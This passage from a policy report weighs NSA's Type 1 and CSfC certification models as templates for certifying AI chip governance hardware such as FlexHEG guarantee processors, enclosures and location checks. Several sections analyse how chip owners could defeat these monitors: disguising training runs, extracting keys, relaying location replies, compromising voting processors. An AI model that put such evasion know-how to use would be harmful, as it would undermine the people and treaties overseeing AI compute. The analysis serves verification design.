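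Authentication is harder to upgrade gradually. If even one device on a network still relies on an old signature method, an attacker with a quantum computer could impersonate it to every device that accepts such signatures. No one is safe from this attack until agencies retire the last old devices or at least revoke their certificates. Under Stern's model schedule, agencies begin in the third year to retire equipment that can't be upgraded.

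Whether a device can be upgraded may depend on how it checks updates. Before installing an update, a device checks the maker's signature, often with a method fixed in its hardware. If a quantum computer can forge that signature, an attacker can install any software, however strong the algorithms in the real update are. NSA's rewritten profiles will therefore all require a quantum-resistant way of installing updates, even where they don't yet require full quantum resistance.

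### Algorithms that may need replacing again

Around the start of December 2026, the AI company Anthropic published research that weakens the mathematics behind the new algorithms, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that Anthropic said its method was no practical threat but that the company was "somewhat less confident" in the two standards over the long run. Geller (2026) cited experts in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised moving to the new algorithms quickly.

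In an advisory published the same week, NSA told agencies to list the public-key algorithms they use and decide what to do about equipment they can't patch. It also stressed that being able to replace an algorithm matters as much as the algorithm's strength, because systems bought now may use the same cryptography for years. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* that NSA warned some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

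On 27 August 2026 the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, asked companies about encryption software that it could install without changing or adding radios, cryptographic cards or other hardware. Replies are due by 27 September. Jamison (2026), in *DOW Seeks Input on Software-Based Post-Quantum Encryption*, reports that the software would encrypt individual packets of data and use ML-KEM-1024 to deliver keys, while the department's programmes move to quantum-resistant cryptography by the end of 2029. The department also asked for encryption at least as strong as AES with a 512-bit key, which is hard to interpret because the longest AES key is 256 bits.

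Such software could protect the contents of messages that pass through an old encryptor. It would not fix the way the encryptor checks updates, and an attacker who took over the computer running the software could read the data before encryption. The department also wants to avoid secret keys loaded in advance, which are a burden to distribute. But CSfC offers those keys as the fallback for long-lived intelligence, and they would still work if someone broke ML-KEM. The notice was a request for information, so it doesn't show that a suitable product exists.

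### When AI finds flaws faster

*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, November 2026) reported that organisations were racing to patch flaws that AI had found in ordinary software, and that the patching could cause glitches. The US director of national intelligence attributed an outage at NSA to such patching. An agency that patches quickly therefore risks breaking its own network. CSfC is more exposed to this risk because all traffic passes through both gateways, so a bad patch to either can cut the link.

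A rough calculation with invented figures illustrates what faster discovery of flaws could do to each model. Suppose each commercial gateway has six serious flaws a year and the agency takes ten days to patch each one. Each layer is then open to attack for 60 days a year, or about 16 percent of the time. If the flaws in the two layers are unrelated, both are open at once about 2.7 percent of the time, or ten days a year. Suppose also that a Type 1 device has one serious flaw every four years, but the maker and NSA take 180 days to get a fix into service. The device is then open to attack for an average of 45 days a year.

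| Pace of discovery | CSfC, both layers open | Type 1 open |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 days a year | 45 days a year |
| Three times as many flaws in commercial code only | 89 days a year | 45 days a year |
| Three times as many flaws in both | 89 days a year | 135 days a year |

If the number of flaws triples, any one product is open to attack for three times as long, but both CSfC layers are open at the same time for nine times as long. The advantage of a second layer therefore shrinks quickly unless agencies patch faster. An agency that cut its patching time to a third would get back to ten days.

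The comparison depends on whether AI will find flaws in Type 1 devices as quickly as in commercial ones, and there are reasons to expect it won't. Attackers can buy a commercial gateway and have AI search its software, or compare a patched version with the old one to see what the maker fixed. Controlled handling keeps most attackers away from a Type 1 device, while NSA has the full design and can run the same AI tools on it first. A purpose-built encryptor can also omit many of the features that give attackers a way into commercial firewalls, such as the web server that the attackers used against Cisco's.

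However, commercial makers receive reports of flaws from outside researchers and have many customers besides NSA demanding quick fixes. If one maker can't keep up, a CSfC customer may be able to switch to another maker's gateway, whereas a Type 1 customer has very few alternatives. A foreign intelligence service that obtained a Type 1 device could also use AI to search it for flaws, and any it found would breach the only layer of encryption.

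CSfC is probably better where an agency has staff who can test and install patches on both layers within days. Type 1 seems better for equipment that administrators seldom reach, such as an encryptor on an unmanned vehicle, provided that serious flaws in it are rare. Even for that equipment, Type 1 would be a poor choice if NSA took months to approve a fix, and NSA publishes no figures on how long approval takes.

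## What would have to be certified in AI chip governance hardware

An encryptor's job is narrow enough for its evaluators to specify. Hardware that governs an AI chip has a broader job. It must monitor the chip's work, check that work against rules, resist tampering by the chip's owner, and accept new rules only from authorized people. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a report for the British research funder ARIA, describes FlexHEG, a design for such hardware. A developer could use it to prove that a training run stayed below an agreed size without revealing the model.

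The design's two main parts are a guarantee processor (a small computer that checks the chip's activity) and a secure enclosure around the equipment. For stronger guarantees, Petrie and Aarne add an interlock that all traffic on the chip's data path passes through. The table lists what an evaluator would have to examine. The properties are the ones Petrie and Aarne want, and the evidence combines their suggestions with what encryptor evaluators would probably ask for.

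| Item | Property claimed | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee processor | Runs only authorised code, keeps its keys secret and has no backdoor | Published design; scans of randomly chosen processors; attacks by expert testers |
| Secure enclosure | Shows that someone has opened it, or disables the chip first | Attempts by skilled teams to open samples; trials in a working data centre |
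| Interlock | Data has no other route into or out of the chip | A trace of every connection; attempts to feed it false data |
| Rules | Forbidden work never passes, and permitted work rarely fails | Trials on known workloads, including disguised ones |
| Authority to update | New rules load only with enough approvals | Review of the code and of how each party guards its signing key |
| Manufacture | Every device matches the design, and no chip escapes without one | Observers at the factory; random samples; matching lists of device keys |

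### The processor and the rules it checks

Petrie and Aarne want outsiders to be able to audit the guarantee processor, so it should be small and simple. It might need only enough computing power to recheck the work of one of the 192 processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. The maker could publish the guarantee processor's design without revealing the AI chip's trade secrets, and inspectors could scan random samples to check that they matched it. Much of the remaining examination would resemble that of encryptors, such as testing the random-number generator and looking for secrets that leak through timing or power use.

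The rules are harder to certify, because someone has to turn an agreement into a program. Petrie and Aarne work through a rule that limits the number of arithmetic operations used to produce any one AI model. A developer might spread a large run over many chips so that no single chip did much of it. Each interlock therefore logs how many operations each chip may have contributed to the data the interlock holds, and attaches this log to everything it sends. The receiving interlock adds any chips missing from its own log and, for chips in both logs, keeps the higher figure.

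Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends the new result back. A's log now lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, for a correct total of 3,000. A single running total would have reached 5,000, because it would have counted A's work twice. A log listing a million chips would take only about 30 megabytes.

The developer could still cheat by taking a half-trained model out of the system and bringing it back disguised as ordinary data. An auditor might have to vouch for any large amount of incoming data, or the device might delay it. If each run could use at most 10²⁶ operations and the delay were three months, a developer who chained runs together to reach 10²⁷ would need more than two years.

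The scheme also assumes that each interlock can count its own chip's operations, perhaps from the chip's performance counters or power use. An evaluator would have to try to defeat this counting too. Even a processor that follows its program correctly could approve a forbidden run if the program's writers had overlooked a way to evade its checks. Testers would need a large collection of permitted and forbidden workloads, which Petrie and Aarne say researchers still have to create.

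### Who may change the rules

A FlexHEG device accepts new rules only if enough of the agreed parties have signed them, say three governments out of five. Minor adjustments might need fewer signatures than a complete replacement. An update can also change who must sign later updates, so an evaluator has to consider every signing arrangement that updates could produce, as well as the current one. Evaluators also look for mistakes like one in Petrie and Aarne's sample code, which is only a sketch. The device counts the signers' names without checking that their keys differ, so a government that got one key listed under two names would have two votes.

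If the device only reports on how the owner has used the chip, updates can be voluntary, because each report lists the rules the device applied. If the device limits use, an owner could avoid a stricter rule by refusing the update. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne propose a chip that stops working unless it regularly receives a licence, and each licence specifies the oldest acceptable version of the rules. With three-month licences, an owner could delay a new rule for up to three months.

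Owners may want a guaranteed minimum of performance that no later update can take away. But then nobody could patch a security flaw in the guaranteed version without the owner's cooperation.

### Parts built into the chip and parts added later

Petrie and Aarne like the interlock because it can treat the AI chip as a black box, so the evaluator doesn't have to trust the chip's internal workings, only to be sure that nothing gets around the interlock. How much traffic the interlock can monitor depends on where it is placed. An Nvidia H100 moves about 3,000 gigabytes a second to and from its memory, 900 over its fast links to neighbouring chips, and 128 over the slower connection to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting this traffic would take about 11, 3 and 0.5 percent of the chip's computing power respectively.

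The network card is the easiest place for an interlock, and data-centre operators can already replace it, as Amazon does in some Nvidia racks. But in Nvidia's NVL72 rack, 72 chips exchange data over fast links that bypass the network card, so an interlock on the card would miss that traffic. The card can also read a chip's memory directly, but the data passes through several other components first, and a sophisticated attacker might falsify it. A certificate for a replacement network card could probably give much more assurance about traffic between racks than about activity inside one.

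Building the guarantee processor into the AI chip would make it much harder for attackers to alter signals that stay inside the chip. It would also prevent smugglers from diverting chips before the processor is fitted. However, outsiders would struggle to audit a processor spread throughout a proprietary chip, so Petrie and Aarne suggest confining it to a separate block with a published design. Building the processor into the chip also takes years and needs the chip manufacturer's help.

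An added card is quicker to deploy and can work with existing chips, but an attacker may try to separate it from the chip. The evaluator would have to examine both the card and its connection to the chip, and someone would have to guard the chips until a technician had fitted the cards.

Changing only the chip's firmware or the software around it would be faster still. Software can give evidence of how someone used a chip, but it can't stop the owner from running software without the checks.

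Manufacturing is difficult to certify for any of these versions. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the factory publish its own list of device keys, so that outsiders can compare them. Scanning random samples would help catch a factory that departed from the design, but it wouldn't reveal a weakness that a state had slipped into the design while helping to write it, such as an enclosure vulnerable to one particular type of laser attack.

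### An attacker who owns the device

An owner who wants to defeat the device may have thousands of identical ones to practise on. Petrie and Aarne distinguish attackers who must avoid getting caught from those who don't care. A company secretly breaking domestic rules would probably confide in only a few trusted employees, though dozens of people at Volkswagen helped cheat on emissions tests. A state secretly violating a treaty might use hundreds of specialists, and one that broke the treaty openly could use thousands.

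The number of devices an attacker has to break depends on the aim. Breaking one may be enough to steal a valuable model, but escaping a limit on chip use could require altering thousands or millions. An attacker might be able to use a single software flaw to defeat all of them, whereas one who goes through the enclosure has to repeat the work on every device. A useful certificate would therefore estimate the cost of breaking each additional device, which Petrie and Aarne say is difficult.

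Detecting tampering may be enough for a treaty that only requires truthful reports of past use. Seals and cameras like those used to monitor nuclear materials could do this if inspectors can visit. A promise about future use requires preventing tampering, because a state that has decided to abandon the treaty won't care about a broken seal. The enclosure has to sense the attack and permanently disable the chip before the attacker gets through. One option is an embedded wire mesh whose electrical properties change when someone cuts it, connected to capacitors that destroy the chip with a voltage surge. The sensors also need a battery, or the attacker could unplug them.

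Either kind of enclosure has to work in a real data centre. Some chips give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the enclosure has to let that heat out. Chips also break down. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused most of the unexpected ones. If technicians often open enclosures to make repairs, an attacker could pass off tampering as maintenance. An enclosure that can destroy a chip must almost never do so by accident.

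Petrie and Aarne suggest certifying the guarantee processor through a process like FIPS 140-3, the US and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules. In April 2025 they counted only four devices with the top rating, level 4, all from IBM or Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken these four, although someone had broken an older IBM device. The makers reveal little about how their tamper protection works, so outsiders can't judge it as they could judge a guarantee processor with a published design.

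Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, so even the top rating would not guarantee security against them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also lists protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge. Petrie and Aarne argue that the hardware doesn't have to be unbreakable if cheaters would lose more than they gain, and they would supplement it with surprise inspections, intelligence work and rewards for whistleblowers. On that view, a government could learn little from a certificate for the device alone unless it also knew how often inspectors would visit.

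### Cost and timetable

Petrie and Aarne guess that operators could accept a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent in typical cases, 5 percent if regulations require the hardware, and 20 percent if it has high-level support. For a $30,000 chip, that is $300 to $600, $1,500 and $6,000. The $200 casing assumed earlier would cost less than the lowest of these amounts, but a casing that can resist a state attacker could cost far more.

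They wanted the hardware ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the huge data centres that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030. But they estimated that parts built into the chip would take 3.7 to 7.9 years: one to four years to add the parts to all the leading chip designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in advanced AI development. If manufacturers began work in December 2026, the transition would finish between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. The estimate does not separately allow time for certification.

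An outside project with $10 million to $100 million might deploy added parts in two to four years if they were easy to fit. In 2025 Petrie and Aarne mentioned a prototype that measured a chip's power use in fine detail. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have announced a complete FlexHEG device, with an interlock and enclosure, that is ready for a data centre. Checking a chip's location is much simpler and closer to practical use.

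### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 there in 2024 and 2025. One way to detect smuggling is to send a signal from a trusted server to the chip and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within four milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 600 kilometres away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly can't be in mainland China. The owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't speed it up.

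The reply proves only that something holding the chip's secret key is nearby. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* warns that someone with physical access to the chip might extract the key. A smuggler could then leave a small computer in Singapore that replies in place of a chip in Shenzhen. Even for a simple location check, an evaluator therefore has to consider an attacker who owns the chip. The paper's prototype recognises a chip by its hardware characteristics instead of a key, and it identified the right chip up to 100 percent of the time in small-scale tests.

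The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require exporters to secure advanced AI chips against diversion. The original 2025 text, published by the House Select Committee on China, defined a chip security mechanism as "a software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism". The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The revised definition explicitly includes periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site.

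Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's text, which lists such audits as one of about four options the Commerce Department can choose from. Exporters might therefore be able to comply without any new hardware to certify. Rehman, who claims no legal experience, objects that the text doesn't require surprise inspections, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrived.

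The revised bill gives Commerce a year after enactment, rather than the original 180 days, to require a mechanism on exported chips, using techniques that are feasible on the day of enactment. Commerce would also have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and two more in which it could, but need not, require them.

The provisions Rehman quotes name no certifier, laboratory or technical standard. The Secretary of Commerce would decide which mechanisms are adequate after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. A separate rule would require reports to Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden destinations, or when someone finds evidence of tampering. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as extremely constrained. The Congressional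 Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would add only $12 million in spending through 2031, which wouldn't pay for much independent testing.

In October 2026, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposed criteria that could fill part of this gap. Jacob Feldgoise, who wrote the report with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, told Tavenner that a method should be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The researchers reviewed five categories of methods, and only physical inspections and one geolocation method, timed signals, met all four criteria. Video inspections, mail-in inspections, inventory software and satellite positioning all failed at least the security criterion.

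The CSET team also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals. A CSET summary recommends combining timed signals with a few inspections. That makes sense because an inspector could find the small computer in Singapore that was responding in place of a missing chip. Feldgoise cautions that timed signals have serious limitations and that nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter.

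Critics doubt that knowing a chip's location is enough. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale, and that a chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The feasibility argument looks weaker since November, when Newsroom America summarised an *MIT Technology Review* report that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster, a backer of the bill, that its tracking requirements were technically doable. The chip industry had opposed the bill. The objection that location doesn't show who is using the chip still stands, and only something closer to FlexHEG would address it.

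*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, asks whether controls embedded in chips would preserve global trust in American technology. Some opponents compare the bill to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a backdoor for the US government. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Foreign buyers would still need someone they trust to check that the system works this way.

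The bill is most likely to become law as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three export-control measures to the defence bill, apparently including the Chip Security Act. On 3 December, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reported that the Senate Banking Committee's chair supported the measures. The next day, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval needed to add them, and that the defence bill's text might appear within days. If Congress enacts the committee's version in December 2026, Commerce will have until December 2027 to require basic mechanisms, and stronger ones might not become compulsory until the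 end of 2030, if at all.

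## Would either model work for AI chip governance hardware?

NSA's two programmes work under conditions that hold for encryptors but may not hold for AI chips. The agency that holds an encryptor wants it to work, and everyone who relies on it trusts NSA. A second layer of encryption doesn't interfere with the first. Several companies are willing to make the products, and an evaluation usually finishes while the product is still worth buying. AI chip governance is furthest from having holders who want the hardware to work and a certifier everyone trusts, but certifiers in other fields have long managed without them.

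### When the holder may be the attacker

NSA's Data at Rest package, its design for stored data, shows how much CSfC depends on a loyal user. The package stops a thief from reading the files on a locked laptop, but NSA doesn't promise that it will stop the thief from altering the machine.

A government monitoring a foreign data centre needs the protection this design lacks, because the chips may spend years in the hands of someone who wants to falsify their reports. Under NSA's approach to laptops, such a chip would probably count as lost from the day it was delivered.

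Type 1 devices have stronger tamper protection, but NSA also relies on the people who hold them to report problems, and a holder trying to defeat the device wouldn't file a report.

NSA could write stricter rules if its customers needed them. It says its capability packages and protection profiles already set physical security requirements, which may include protection against tampering. A profile for AI chips could therefore name the owner as an attacker. This requirement would be easy to write, but laboratories would also have to test whether chips can resist attacks by their owners. The laboratories with the most practice at this are probably those that evaluate smart cards.

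Banks, phone companies and pay-television broadcasters give smart cards to people who might profit from breaking them. A television subscriber who extracts the keys from one card can sell copies. European laboratories evaluate these cards under the Common Criteria, the same standard NIAP uses, but they treat the cardholder as a possible attacker. They probe the card's circuits with microscopic needles, disturb them with lasers and voltage spikes, and look for traces of the key in the card's power use.

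The laboratory then scores each attack by the time, skill, equipment, inside knowledge and number of samples it took. It gives one score for discovering the attack and another for repeating it on another card. For AI chips, the score for repeating an attack matters more against an owner who wants to escape a limit on use, and the score for discovering it matters more against a thief who wants a model.

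Smart cards are an imperfect precedent, however. In 2010 the engineer Christopher Tarnovsky showed that he could read protected data out of an Infineon security chip, a kind that had passed Common Criteria evaluation, after months of work with acid and fine needles. The chips with the ROCA flaw had also passed. Card issuers can tolerate such failures because they can cancel a compromised card and post a new one for a few dollars. Data centre operators will not replace a building full of $30,000 chips as readily. AI chips also have to get rid of 1,200 watts of heat, which smart cards do not.

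European evaluators also test larger tamper-resistant boxes, including one with a job much like a guarantee processor's. Most lorries in the European Union must carry a tachograph, which records how long the driver has been at the wheel. The haulier owns the device and may want it to record fewer hours. Some drivers cheated without opening the certified unit by putting a magnet on the motion sensor at the gearbox. The tachograph then correctly recorded a false signal that the lorry was standing still. The EU later required new tachographs to compare the sensor with a second, independent source of motion data. An evaluator of AI chip hardware would likewise have to look for ways to feed the device false inputs, perhaps from the chip's performance counters, as well as ways to break into it.

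### Whether other governments would trust the certifier

A foreign government asked to rely on a Type 1 certificate would have to consider whether NSA had left itself a way in. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the companion report on international uses of FlexHEG, mentions long-standing suspicions that NSA weakened two American standards: the Data Encryption Standard (DES) of the 1970s and Dual EC, the random-number generator behind the Juniper backdoor.

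The suspicion about DES was at least partly wrong. NSA had influenced its internal tables without explaining why, and in the 1990s the designers revealed that the tables protected against an attack the public hadn't known about in the 1970s. The short key was a separate worry. The suspicion about Dual EC was much better founded.

A third case, which ended in October 2026, is the most useful for judging how a secretive certifier might lose trust and regain it. In 2000 NIST published a set of elliptic curves, the mathematical objects on which much of the internet's public-key cryptography now depends. A scrambling function turned an arbitrary starting number, or seed, into part of each curve's equation. The scrambling should stop a designer from choosing a weak curve and working backwards to its seed. But a designer who tried enough seeds might find one that produced a weak curve, and NSA had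 supplied the seeds without saying where they came from.

The usual story was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had made the seeds for NIST's elliptic curves by hashing a joke about deserving a raise. According to an account relayed by Schneier (2023) in *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds*, Solinas later tried to reconstruct the seeds so that NIST could show they were harmless, but he had forgotten the phrase. NSA's own use of the curves didn't prove they had no backdoor, since one that only NSA could open would have posed little danger to NSA.

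Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) traced the seeds to an ordinary random-number generator rather than a joke. The generator started from the time on a computer's clock in 1997 and 1998. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, wrote a separate program to check the result. Valsorda's *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) explains that this method would have left NSA very little room to cheat. Two years contain about 63 million seconds. Even if NSA could have picked any of those seconds and any of the first 16 suitable curves from each, it would have had about a billion (2³⁰) options, far fewer than the roughly 2⁷⁰ that the most detailed theory of a backdoor needed.

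Nobody knows why NIST published only about half of the valid seeds that the method yields. Valsorda allowed for this in the estimate, so it doesn't revive the theory. The suspicion was therefore almost certainly unfounded, as most specialists had already thought. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) still considers it reasonable, given what NSA did with Dual EC.

Outsiders could clear NSA only because NIST had published the seeds, which let them test an explanation. They couldn't have done that with a secret requirement. NSA could have avoided the dispute by recording its method and publishing it in 2000. If a certifier of AI chip hardware wants foreign governments to trust it, it should explain each choice at the time, because decades later the person who knows the reason may have forgotten it or died.

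There are already signs of the same suspicion about chips. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any.

### How nuclear inspectors deal with distrust

People who plan how to verify nuclear disarmament have worked on a similar problem for decades. An inspecting country may want to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead before the owner dismantles it. A radiation detector can do this, but its full readings would reveal secrets about the warhead's design, so the instrument needs a barrier that reduces them to a yes or no. Neither side may trust an instrument supplied by the other, because the owner could build it to always show yes and the inspector could build it to secretly store the readings.

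In specialists' terms, the owner *certifies* that the instrument won't leak secrets, and the inspector *authenticates* that its answers are genuine. Neither has to accept the other's verdict. FlexHEG devices would need both certification and authentication, because the owner of the AI chips wants to protect its models and the other parties want truthful reports. NSA's programmes provide only one verdict, for users who are all on the same side.

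From 2007, British and Norwegian scientists developed such an instrument together. They kept the electronics simple so that both sides could understand every part. The basic procedure is to make several identical copies, use one chosen at random, and let the inspectors take others apart. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton built a prototype around a 1970s processor design used in early home computers, reasoning that nobody would have planted a backdoor for warhead inspections in it.

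Random selection is the easiest part to apply to AI chips. Suppose that taking a device apart always reveals an alteration. If a cheat has altered 10 percent of the devices, a random sample of 29 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one altered device. If the cheat has altered 1 percent, inspectors need a sample of 299 for the same chance. These numbers hardly depend on whether there are ten thousand devices or a million, so a small sample can catch large-scale cheating. Sampling is almost useless, though, against an attacker who needs only one altered device to steal a model.

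Sampling also works best before the devices go into service, because an owner is unlikely to let inspectors take away a device that has handled its most valuable model. But inspectors can't learn from factory samples what happened to the other devices afterwards, so they still need a secure enclosure, seals and visits.

The nuclear precedent is encouraging about design but much less so about politics. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on shared instruments from 1996 to 2002, then stopped without putting them to use. No treaty has yet relied on such an instrument to confirm that a warhead was dismantled. A warhead detector takes a single measurement while both sides watch, whereas a guarantee processor would run for years in a building that one side controls. A 1970s processor also couldn't keep up with an AI chip, so parties would have to trust modern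 electronics.

Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body start with a provisional standard based on existing technology while it develops something better. They think reviewers could probably establish trust in an existing design for the processor's logic and software, because experts can check these after the fact and sometimes prove them correct. They are less hopeful about existing enclosures, because physical defences are harder to analyse, which makes a weakness easier to hide. For the enclosure, they favour a new joint design in which each country has to justify its choices to the others.

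### Whether layers of monitoring add up

Applying CSfC's central idea to an AI chip would mean putting two monitors on it instead of one. Petrie and Aarne suggest buying guarantee processors from several manufacturers, running the same instructions on all of them and comparing the results. With three processors, the device could settle disagreements by a vote. But they warn that this may make it easier for a single compromised processor to sabotage the chip.

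The voting rule matters because a monitor can mistakenly let forbidden work through or stop permitted work. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker has a 5 percent chance of getting forbidden work past any one processor, that each processor wrongly stops permitted work 1 percent of the time, and that the processors' mistakes are independent.

If two processors must both approve, the attacker has to fool both, and the chance of that is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. But permitted work stops if either processor wrongly rejects it, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.99², or about 0.02. If two out of three must approve, the attacker has to fool at least two, and permitted work stops only if at least two wrongly reject it.

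| Arrangement | Forbidden work gets through | Permitted work stops |
|---|---|---|
| One processor | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Two, and both must approve | 0.0025 | about 0.02 |
| Three, and two must approve | about 0.007 | about 0.0003 |

If the last column gave monthly chances for each of 16,000 chips, the two-processor arrangement would wrongly stop about 320 chips a month and the three-processor arrangement about five. An operator would probably insist on the three-processor vote, even though it lets through nearly three times as much forbidden work.

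The comparison changes if one processor is compromised. If a government can send a secret signal that makes its processor object to everything, it can switch off every chip that needs approval from both processors. Under two-out-of-three voting, the other two processors can outvote it, and permitted work stops only about 2 percent of the time. But voting does worse if the compromised processor instead approves everything, because the attacker then needs to fool only one of the two honest processors. The chance of that is nearly 10 percent, twice the risk of using a single honest processor.

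All of these results assume that the attacker has to attack each processor separately. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which one enclosure protects both the AI chip and the secure processor beside it. An attacker who gets inside without setting off the sensors could alter the connections to every processor, or the circuit that counts their votes.

If the attacker has a 5 percent chance of defeating the enclosure, the chance of getting forbidden work through is 0.05 plus 0.95 times the figure in the table. That is about 0.098 with one processor and about 0.052 with two that must both approve. The second processor now cuts the risk by less than half, instead of by a factor of 20. Adding more processors cannot bring the risk below 0.05.

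Aarne and Petrie recognise this problem and suggest placing one enclosure inside another, each from a different group of countries. If the attacker had an independent 5 percent chance of defeating each enclosure and each processor, using two of each would reduce the total risk to about 0.5 percent. However, two enclosures would trap more heat and slow repairs, and a single laser technique might defeat both.

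The processors can also share a mistake without anyone opening the enclosure. If they run the same rules on the same readings, a developer who disguises a forbidden training run may fool them all. Comparing their outputs can reveal that one processor has departed from the rules, but not that the rules are flawed. A second source of data would help more, as it did with the tachograph. Petrie and Aarne recommend combining independent measurements, such as power use and network traffic, so that an attacker has to falsify all of them consistently.

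Their reports don't discuss another difference from encryption. In a CSfC link, only the inner encryptor handles readable data, but every guarantee processor has to read the chip's work to check it, so each additional supplier is another party that might steal the model. Petrie and colleagues would limit this danger by letting nothing leave the device without the owner's permission and review. The evaluator would have to confirm that no processor could hide a message in the reports the owner approved.

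### Where rival makers would come from

CSfC could start quickly because companies already sold VPN gateways to private customers, but nobody sells a complete FlexHEG device. Few companies supply the parts, and in April 2025 the only enclosures with the top FIPS rating came from two American companies, IBM and Private Machines. A rule that accepted any two companies as independent would not reassure a government that distrusted the United States.

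A certification programme can create a market. If every advanced chip needed a certified guarantee processor, companies would have a reason to make them, and a public profile would specify what to build. Petrie and colleagues described a prototype made from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, most of which went on the AI processor. They didn't intend it to meet all of their security requirements, but it suggests that cost wouldn't keep new makers out of the early stages.

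Makers could also build on open designs. Aarne and Petrie name OpenTitan, a design for a security chip, Caliptra, a security block for data-centre chips, and seL4, the small core of an operating system. Governments or philanthropists could increase the limited funding for these projects. A public design is easier for foreigners to inspect, but two makers who both started from OpenTitan might share its flaws, which would make their processors less independent. That seems acceptable for a treaty, because rival governments worry more about a flaw that one side planted than about a flaw that neither side knows about. Using a processor from each side deals with planted flaws even if the two share much of their code.

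Two rival blocs could therefore each supply a processor, and the device would lock itself if the outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie give the example of security costs rising from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's price. They add that countries outside both blocs could rely on the device as long as they didn't expect the blocs to collude. A country without the most advanced factories could probably still take part, because a guarantee processor needs far less computing power than the chip it checks.

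The blocs could also make enclosures for each other, with the United States building those for Chinese data centres and China building those for American ones. Each would then have a strong reason to build an enclosure that the other couldn't open. Aarne and Petrie think this could work because the country that built an enclosure wouldn't have access to it once it was in use. They reject the same arrangement for processors because a country could use a hidden flaw in the licensing system to shut down its rival's chips.

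### Keeping up with new chips

Nvidia now aims to release new AI chips about once a year, so a chip could be superseded before a certification as slow as Type 1 is complete. Aarne and Petrie also point out that chip companies tend to cut back on security testing as they hurry to stay ahead of competitors, and that their customers are poorly placed to notice.

Evaluators would have more time than the gap between chip releases suggests, because each chip takes much longer than that to design. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that a major change to an Nvidia design takes about three years to reach customers. Evaluators who joined at the start of the design process, as NSA does with Type 1 products, could do most of their work before the chip went into production. Because design periods overlap, they would need access to several secret designs at once.

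Smart-card makers save time by dividing the evaluation. A laboratory evaluates the chip first, and whoever later evaluates an operating system or payment application on that chip can reuse the results. The same method would suit a guarantee processor that stayed the same across several generations of AI chip. If a team needed 18 months to evaluate the processor and four months to examine its connection to each new chip, four generations would take 34 months of work, compared with 72 if the team evaluated everything again each time. More importantly, evaluation would delay each new chip by four months instead of 18.

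This saving depends on the connection changing less than the chip does. That would be possible if the processor were on a separate card or in a self-contained block with a fixed interface, but not if it were spread throughout the chip. The enclosure is likely to be the slowest part, because new chips have different shapes and give off more heat.

AI may speed up some of the evaluation. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that an AI model found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed quantum-resistant signature scheme, and a better attack on a shortened version of AES. Neither attack affects systems in use. Evaluators could use similar models to look for weaknesses in a guarantee processor's published design before approving it, though someone would still have to test the enclosure with drills and lasers. Attackers could search the same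 design with newer models after approval, so a certificate might need renewing whenever AI improved, even if the hardware hadn't changed.

### Four options for three uses

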